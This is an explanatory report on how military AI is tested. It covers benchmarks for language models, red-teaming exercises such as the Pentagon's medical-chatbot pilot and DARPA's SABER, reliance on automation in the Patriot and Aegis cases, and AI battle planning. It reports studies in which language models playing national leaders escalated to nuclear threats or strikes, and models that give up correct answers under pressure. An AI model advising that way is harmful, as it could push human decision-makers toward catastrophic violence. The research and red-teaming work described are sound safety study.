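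Engineers can fix this by calculating a separate threshold for each type of vehicle. For a 95% guarantee, they need at least 19 held-out examples of the type, because with fewer, no finite threshold is high enough. An army may not have that many examples of a new enemy launcher. Groups also overlap, since the same vehicle can belong to the groups for launchers, vehicles in woodland and vehicles seen from above. Roth described newer methods that aim for 95% coverage within every group that engineers specify in advance, even when groups overlap. These methods still can't ensure that coverage for a group nobody thought to specify.

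### Testing language models

Language models are harder to score than detectors because many of their tasks have no single right answer. The Pentagon's 2024 manual does not cover generative AI, so researchers and companies have produced most of the public tests. They usually compare models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions.

Defence benchmarks mostly measure knowledge of military rules and the ability to apply them on paper. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) has 519 prompts based on US military doctrine, including the law of war, and records correct answers and refusals. Results varied substantially across 21 commercial and open-source models. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests military decision-making and found that closed models consistently did better than open-source ones. This matters to forces that want to run a model on their own computers, which is easiest with an open-source one.

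*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark on doctrine and defence news, and a model adapted to military use with similar material. The model did well on that benchmark and remained competitive on general tasks. This result shows that such training can teach a model the subject, but it is weaker evidence that the model would help a staff officer write a better plan.

Readers need to look at accuracy and refusals together to interpret such scores. A model that refuses 30% of questions and gets 95% of the rest right has answered only 66.5% of all the questions correctly. That may be acceptable for a legal adviser's assistant but not for a tool that a unit depends on during an attack. The size of the benchmark also limits what readers can conclude. A score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way on 519 questions, and about eight points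 on 50 questions about a single topic.

*ARMOR 2025* and *WARBENCH* both came out by May 2026, so their results are out of date for anyone choosing among the models available now. No public, defence-specific error rate appears to exist for the versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT that Pentagon staff were using in late 2026. General tests can't replace one, because a model's mathematics score is a poor guide to how well it summarises an intelligence report.

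The Pentagon's own benchmarking hasn't publicly filled this gap either. In February 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and Scale AI began a pilot project to develop ways to test and compare models for defence, but the CDAO doesn't appear to have published scores for individual models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls such projects "too ad hoc and narrow" and says that the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks. It recommends that the department lead the work itself, keep the results in a central repository and require companies to take part before they win contracts.

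Published benchmarks have a further weakness, known as contamination. If the questions find their way into a model's training data, the model may have seen the answers, and its score will be too high. O'Brien recommends that evaluators write their own questions, and compares benchmarks to developmental tests. For a tool that answers questions from a collection of military documents, O'Brien suggests several kinds of trial:

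- questions that contain a false statement, to see whether the model corrects the user
- questions that the documents can't answer, for which the right response is "I don't know"
- pairs of questions that differ only in a typing error, or in the order of the facts
- a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", to see whether the model abandons a correct answer

These trials are closer than a doctrine exam to what a tired officer might type. Each one can also be scored as a pass or a failure, whereas experts may disagree about the best decision in a simulated crisis. Testers have to clear the conversation between questions, because the trials aren't independent if an earlier answer can influence a later one.

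Developers often use another language model to mark the thousands of answers, which distorts the scores. Suppose the marking model correctly judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A system that is right 95% of the time will score 86%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 74%. The order is correct, but both scores are too low and the gap between them has shrunk from 15 points to 12. O'Brien would use automatic marking for simple facts and a panel of human experts for summaries and reasoning.

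### When test results expire

Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026 and that the Pentagon was planning to add more models. Test results for one model do not transfer to the model that replaces it, even when both have the same product name. Small changes to the software around a model, such as how it searches documents, can also noticeably alter the model's answers.

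A test result can become outdated even if the software hasn't changed. The 2024 manual lists new sensors, new sources of data and changes in the threat as reasons to evaluate a system again. The Department of Defense requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger a new operational test. It also tells testers to help detect changes in incoming data and to support ways of reverting to an earlier version if problems appear.

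Repeating a full test is rarely practical. A system that had to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence would need 299 trials without a failure after each update, or 3,588 a year if it were updated monthly. Few armies could stage that many with live vehicles, so most repeat tests have to run automatically on stored data.

Testers learn most from stored data by comparing two versions of a system case by case. If the old version got 950 of 1,000 images right and the new one gets 955, the new version might have fixed 30 old errors and introduced 25 new ones. If most of the new errors involve launchers in woodland, a unit fighting in a forest should keep the old version, and its crews need to know why.

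Stored tests also become less informative with reuse. Each time developers see which cases a model failed and adjust it, the model fits those cases better. After enough rounds, a good score shows only that the model fits the test. This is why the manual calls for one set of data that is kept from developers and expected to grow.

In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a presentation for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) recommend treating testing as a process instead of a single event. There is no agreement on how often to test, and the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon study which intervals suit different levels of risk. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, but a model may change the day after its annual check. It would be safer to record the software version, conditions and date with every result,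 and to treat the result as out of date once the version or conditions change substantially.

### Readiness scales for military AI

Commanders and buyers rarely read test reports in full, so the Pentagon often summarises a technology's maturity in a single number, its technology readiness level. The levels run from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real operations. Level 7 means engineers have demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment.

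*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that technology readiness levels suit hardware better than AI. A model could reach level 7 in one demonstration and still fail on data unlike its training data. The levels also don't measure the quality of that data or whether operators understand the system. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose adding five criteria.

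| Criterion | What assessors would check |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The system's behaviour fits the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement |
| Justified confidence | Tests in varied conditions, including difficult ones, show acceptable performance and reveal how the system fails |
| Governance | Someone is responsible for versions, audits, monitoring and shutting the system down |
| Data readiness | The training and test data are accurate, varied and suited to the mission |
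| Human readiness | Operators have the training and procedures to use the system and know its limits |

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on all five. This is better than averaging the scores, because excellent data can't compensate for a crew that doesn't know when to distrust the machine. Setting the minimums also requires officials to decide whether a given error rate is tolerable for a particular job. An error rate of 5% might be acceptable in a system that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon.

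Browne and Bailey don't give numerical minimums that apply across systems, and they admit that judging alignment is partly a matter of values. Two assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same evidence. They also don't show that systems with good ratings do better in the field, which they would need to show to justify using the ratings. They base their case for the framework on reasoning and on the feasibility of the individual checks.

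At the Army workshop, Heather Frase proposed a complementary scale, modelled on how the US Food and Drug Administration classifies medical devices. It would sort AI systems by risk and complexity so that testers could decide before testing how much evidence to require. If the two ideas were combined, a low-risk translation tool could pass after a few dozen trials, while a targeting system would need hundreds. Either rating would still apply only to the version tested, so a buyer shown a "level 7" rating would have to ask which version it covered.

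## What red-teaming finds and what it leaves unmeasured

A red team that makes a system fail shows that someone can provoke the failure, but not how often it will happen in service. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 100 questions of a certain kind. A team that asks 300 of these questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. Its report might contain the same finding if the chatbot failed on one question in ten.

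An enemy can also turn a rare flaw into a common one, as in the earlier example of the camouflage nets. An operational test with a few hundred trials would probably miss a flaw that affects one ordinary image in 10,000, but a red team has a better chance of finding it before the enemy does.

Red teams choose their methods to suit the opponent they are imitating. Against a drone, they may alter the surroundings, interfere with its sensors or break into the computers that hold its training data. Their access also varies, from a full view of the model's internals to almost none. Readers need to know how much access a team had, because an enemy may be unable to exploit a flaw that the team could reach only with the model's code.

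### What a commander can infer from many findings, or from none

Red-team findings prove that a system has particular faults, but the number of findings is much less informative because it depends on how many people searched, for how long and what they counted as a fault. Ten people with a month and full access may find more faults in a good system than two people find in a bad one in an afternoon. A commander can use the counts to compare two systems only if similar teams put similar effort into both.

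An empty list is reassuring only if the team was likely to find a fault that was there. Imagine a commander who thinks there is a 60% chance that a system has a serious fault. If a strong team, which would find such a fault 80% of the time, reports nothing, the chance falls to 23%:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.23

If the team would find the fault only 20% of the time, the same empty report lowers the chance that the fault exists only to 55%. Organisers can estimate a team's skill by planting known faults in the system and counting how many the team finds.

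Militaries can also have two red teams test the same system separately, then use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the faults that are hard to find. Even so, a commander learns something from the estimate about what the teams missed, which neither list shows alone.

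### The Pentagon's exercise with medical chatbots

In January 2025 the Pentagon announced the results of a red-teaming exercise on chatbots for military medicine. Its AI office, the CDAO, had hired the technology organisation Humane Intelligence to run the exercise with military health agencies. According to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

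The participants were volunteers from the military health system. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that organisers had asked the volunteers to imitate real situations using fictional patients (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’*, 2025). The spokesperson said some biases related to demographics but gave few other details.

The announcement did not explain how the organisers scored a finding, and it gave no severity ratings, results for each model or number of attempts. The total is about four findings per person. That would be roughly one finding for every five conversations if each person held 20 conversations with the models, or one for every 50 if each held 200. Without a count of conversations, a hospital can't tell whether 800 findings is a high number. Since the participants were imitating ordinary clinical work, a count would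 have given at least a rough idea of how often doctors might encounter problems.

The exercise probably uncovered faults that engineers would have missed, because a clinician can recognise a plausible summary that leaves out something vital. The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises. For each finding, testers would write down the input and what a safe answer must contain, then put the same question to every model several times to get a failure rate that buyers can compare. That rate would be higher than in ordinary practice, because the questions come from cases that have already caused trouble.

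The spokesperson would not name the three models, saying the organisers had hidden the names to prevent bias. Hiding them from participants is good practice during a test, but because the names stayed secret afterwards, a hospital choosing a chatbot could not learn from the public results which of the three to avoid.

### SABER and red-teaming in the field

Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls an AI model's input can manipulate its output. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on defences against such attacks. But most published attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could often inspect the model. *SABER*, DARPA's web page for a newer programme, describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

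In its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA sets out a program to build a model red team that can attack military AI systems in realistic field conditions. DARPA argues that laboratory studies give only an upper limit on how well attacks work, because an attacker in the field must first get access to the system and then cope with weather, glare and a moving target. Laboratory results may therefore make commanders too pessimistic about AI, though DARPA also suspects that an enemy who combined several methods could do real harm.

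The programme lasts 24 months and has two exercises of nine months each.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Self-driving ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, heat sensors, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras and heat sensors |
| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Lower the drone's rate of successful missions |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

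Each exercise consists of four experiments, each lasting about a week. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools to set a baseline. In the other three, it uses new tools that contractors have developed. The team gets no passwords or copies of the model beforehand.

DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. DARPA wants *R* to be 10%, 20% and 40% above the baseline in the three later experiments.

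For example, suppose an attack cuts a vehicle's average speed from 20 kilometres an hour to 10, so *P* is 0.5. If *T* is 0.6, *C* is 0.4 and the weights are equal, *R* is 2. The team could reach the 40% target, an *R* of 2.8, by cutting *T* to 0.30 and *C* to 0.27 without slowing the vehicle further. Counting time and cost makes sense because an enemy is more likely to use a quick, cheap attack. But a commander who wants to know how badly the vehicle would perform needs to see *P* separately.

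Another weakness of the comparison with the baseline is that the team attacks the same kind of vehicle for nine months, so it may improve by getting to know the vehicle even if the new tools add nothing. DARPA could check this by giving the new tools to a fresh team, or by having an experienced team go back to the old ones.

SABER also doesn't cover language models, as DARPA told bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It doesn't pay for repairs to the systems the team attacks, although the team will share what it learns with the systems' developers. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

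DARPA does not appear to have released any results by early December 2026. The programme started later than its first documents suggested. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said its field tests were still to come. If the 24 months began with BAE's contract, the exercise with ground vehicles should run from about June 2026 to February 2027.

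Detailed results may never become public, but they could still influence decisions inside the Pentagon. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, lists the operational test office among the programme's partners. That office could use SABER's methods in its own tests.

### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the public evidence on how language models behave in military crises comes from simulations run by outside researchers. These simulations resemble red-teaming because the researchers choose situations that might bring out dangerous advice.

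*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reviews two well-known studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now long out of date, but newer ones have shown some of the same behaviour.

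Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

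No model surrendered ground or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Payne reports that one model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A red team that tried only open-ended games might have wrongly called the model cautious.

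Twelve games per model are too few to measure such differences precisely. The 329 turns aren't independent samples, because each turn depends on earlier ones in the same game. The rules also pushed the games towards escalation. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, never a milder one.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, used a simpler format to collect far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis. The team varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether extra sentences raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use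 conventional force, threaten nuclear force or use nuclear force.

The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, though most of GLM's were threats. Gemini chose no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also chose actual nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9%. An average "aggression" score would have hidden this combination. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added pressure raised the nuclear share for three models.

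The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in at least four runs on 67%. On the remaining third, they chose no option more than three times. Some of this variation came from the test itself, which used a setting that makes answers vary and shuffled the options each time. But neither should change the advice of a model that strongly favors one response to the crisis.

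### Would a model behave the same way in a headquarters?

A simulated crisis may be a poor guide to what happens when a military staff uses a model. Officers would be more likely to ask it to summarise reports or draft options than to put it in command. They would argue about its suggestions and could reject all of them. A model may also write more aggressively when playing a leader in a game than when helping with a plan.

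Jensen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that their multiple-choice format is "not meant to reproduce" how people use or should use language models, but defend it as a way to change one detail at a time and see what difference it makes. They add that military planners do prepare several courses of action for a leader to compare, and that a model could influence a nuclear decision by shaping the analysis the leader receives, even if a human makes the final choice. To check whether the fixed options distorted the answers, they repeated some prompts with "None of the above" added.

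Payne argues that longer games reveal things that single questions can't, such as how a model responds after an opponent breaks its word. But Payne says AI simulations are valuable only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

These replies justify using simulations to find out what changes a model's advice, but not treating GLM's 23% as a forecast, because the figure depends on which crises the experts wrote. It isn't an error rate either, since the scenarios have no correct answers and a nuclear threat might sometimes be sound strategy. Jensen and colleagues similarly say their test can't rule out that the differences between countries are appropriate.

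The inconsistency is more likely to matter in a headquarters. If a model would recommend a threat in one answer out of five, an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of not seeing that recommendation. An officer who does see it may take it for the model's usual answer. The officer can check by asking the same question several times in fresh conversations. To learn whether the model changes decisions, researchers would have to give comparable groups of officers the same crisis, let only some of the groups use the model, and compare their plans.

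### Turning findings into better-founded confidence

A list of 800 findings is too long for a commander to use, so someone has to rank them. A severity rating should reflect how much harm a fault could do, how easily an enemy or an ordinary user could trigger it, and whether the operator would notice. A spelling mistake in a medical summary and the omission of a drug allergy each count as one finding, but only the omission could kill a patient. Callahan suggests giving operators the results as a "user's guide" to a system's weaknesses. A page on the five worst faults would probably help them more than the full list.

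After a repair, testers have to try the system again on cases the developer hasn't seen. Suppose a medical chatbot leaves out an allergy in six of 200 fictional notes. The developer adjusts it, and it gets all 200 right, but it still leaves out an allergy in five of 200 new notes. The adjustment corrected its output on the old notes but hardly reduced the fault on new ones. Like any update, the repair may also have introduced new faults.

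The next buyer also needs to see the results. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the CDAO's rapid-adoption team red-team models before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also proposes that the shared repository of test results include lessons learned and track models across versions. A hospital command could then look up a model that an Army unit had already tested, and spend its time on the faults that matter most to doctors. The entry for each fault would have to include the model and version, the red team's access to the model, the number of attempts and the result of any retest.

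Secrecy makes it harder to share red-team findings, because a detailed account of a weakness could help an enemy exploit it. The Pentagon could keep the attack method secret and still tell every cleared buyer which version failed, at what task and how badly. Suppliers may object to having their failures recorded, but they would have less reason to if the record also included their fixes.

A well-ranked, up-to-date record changes nothing if officials can ignore it. Unlike the operational test office, a red team has no power to hold up production. Its findings would have more effect if the official who approves the system had to answer each serious one in writing, by ordering a repair, restricting the system's use, withdrawing it or accepting the risk. Accepting a known fault may be the right choice in an emergency. A later reviewer could use the signed answer to check whether the official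 understood the fault and whether the reasons for accepting it still hold.

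## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

All three views of how much checking military AI needs depend on whether people notice when the software is wrong. Supporters of testing first still need crews to handle faults the testers missed. Supporters of fast fielding expect early users to find the faults, and Plummer would even let them judge which systems deserve trust. Sceptics such as Khlaaf expect operators to approve whatever the software proposes.

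### How researchers measure reliance

Overreliance means accepting an output that is wrong, often because of automation bias. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right, or refusing the tool altogether. In a trial by DARPA, a fighter pilot switched off an AI aid before it could help, convinced that it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Each problem has its own rate:

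overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

To measure either, researchers need to know the right answer and what the user thought before seeing the advice. Otherwise they can't distinguish a user who changed a correct answer to follow the software's wrong advice from one who had already made the same mistake. An analyst who misses a launcher because the software raised no alert has also relied on it too much. An experiment in which the software always gives advice can't detect that kind of error.

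The two rates together determine whether a human check reduces errors. Suppose the software is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer accepts a share *o* of its wrong outputs and rejects a share *u* of its right ones. The error rate after review is

(1 − a)o + au

Without the reviewer it would be 1 − *a*, so the review helps only if

au < (1 − a)(1 − o)

If software labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, a reviewer who catches 60 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 45 correct labels reduces the total to 85 errors. If the same reviewer overrules 90 correct labels, 130 errors remain, more than if no one had checked. With software that is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors can overrule only about 2% of its correct labels before adding more errors than they remove.

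This sum counts all errors equally. A commander choosing targets may accept many needless rejections to prevent one wrongful strike, but in missile defence a needless rejection may let a missile through.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the invasion of Iraq to shoot down ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classifies each object on its radar by how it flies and whether it answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). An operator has to approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

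On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the missile's symbol coming straight at them, queried the object and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the problems that contributed to what happened in that minute. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile had to cover types from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from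 the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crews had practised recognising generic threats but had trained little on Iraq's weapons or on false alarms. The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, if the crew had waited. US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

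After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this check failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

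Patriot crews had some reason to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, recalled in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the displays showed missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and certainly or probably stopped every one. The board identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

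- The main IFF mode performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Patriot, airborne radar planes and Aegis ships did not share and match their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's procedures, displays and software were a poor match for the war. Its operation was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software.

Heavy automation would have suited a mass missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. With some 60 batteries operating, there were potentially millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If the system made one fatal mistake per million sightings, two million sightings would produce two losses. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, or two in 11. A crew that trusted every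 alarm would therefore have been wrong fairly often, even though the software misjudged only a tiny share of the aircraft it tracked.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on the software's development and blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its contractors. The two explanations are compatible. A better-trained crew might have questioned the symbol, and developers who understood the battlefield better might have written criteria that never produced it.

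Neither explanation puts much blame on the operators. Hawley says they did what the Army had trained them to do, and that he had warned the Army about such failures in a 1992 paper. Similar incidents had occurred in operational tests before the war. After the losses, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon to get permission first. No more missiles came, but the restriction shows how quickly a military can go from overtrusting a system to underusing it.

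### How the Navy runs Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system finds, tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles with about as much automation as Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from the Georgetown research centre CSET, compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described Patriot training as rote drill. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told them to get aircraft to look at an unidentified contact if there was time.

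The Navy's approach guards against overreliance, but people can also reject correct information from the machine. In 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

A more recent case shows how much the Navy's method depends on the crew. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. People aboard mistook the downed jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reported. U.S. Fleet Forces Command blamed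 too little training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of equipment failures.

These disasters are too few to show which service has the lower error rate. A warship also has more people and better communications than a battery in the desert, so the Army could not simply copy the Navy's methods.

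### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Accidents show how reliance on a machine can go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires controlled experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy.

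They began with five practice rounds, with no time limit, and learned after each whether they were right. Ten harder rounds followed, in which they had ten or seven seconds and some features were partly or completely hidden. After giving a first answer, most received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst
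- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it
- whether the advice was right or wrong

In a control condition there was no advice and no chance to change the answer.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell with their background in AI, an index of their knowledge, familiarity and use. The predicted switching rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding.

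Switching answers isn't always overreliance, because some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice round, when guessing would give 2.5, and a person who is guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data on real experts.

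Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of answer changes that were correct rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Those with more background seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to learn about AI, so the difference may come from something else, such as general ability.

### The same test at West Point

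For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The cadets' figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4% to 12%, because they made only 20 such errors. As a share of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, these errors occurred in 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public.

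Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45%, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from overreliance doesn't prevent underreliance. The 44% is hard to accept as a measure of distrust because it seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, so there was no answer to change. The paper describes the trials as cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis has 516 of them, nearly as many as all the rounds with AI advice. That total would be roughly 524, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine.

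The result on overreliance is more solid, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. Cadets scored 77% when practising, against the public's 52%, and although the researchers adjusted for this, other differences may remain. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The survey also took only about 12 minutes, with no one's life at stake. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the Patriot losses, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and experiments of this kind don't reproduce those conditions.

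### Battle plans in eight seconds

The Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments tried AI on a harder task, one where a reviewer can't check the answer by looking at a picture. In July's DASH-2, AI tools and battle staffs chose aircraft and weapons to strike a set of targets. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the staffs produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in about eight seconds. He added that some of the AI plans weren't viable because of mistakes such as choosing an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day.

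Official accounts were more positive. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) described the software's accuracy in DASH-2 as "on par" with human performance. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported much better figures for the AI than for the staffs in DASH-3, held that September.

| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
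| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan operations across air, sea, space and cyberspace |
| Time taken by staffs | About 16 minutes for three plans | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by AI | About eight seconds for ten plans | Under a minute |
| Viable plans from staffs | No figure published | 48% |
| Viable plans from AI | 70% in one case | 97% for the best tool |

The accounts of DASH-2 are consistent with each other, because staffs make mistakes too, and software can match their accuracy and still produce plans that won't work. In the case where 70% of recommendations were valid, officials said that a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

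The 97% and 48% come from a different experiment with a different task, so they aren't a correction of Claude's remarks. They also compare the best of several AI tools with staffs working under difficult conditions. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the organisers had deliberately stressed participants and given them problems outside their usual training. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staffs had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and often forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the same material so its software could read it.

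DASH-3 also provides little evidence that developers had fixed the weather problem. The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The best tool planned faster and better than these staffs, and tools built with today's models would probably do better still. But the experiment doesn't show how such a tool compares with an experienced staff doing familiar work on its own network.

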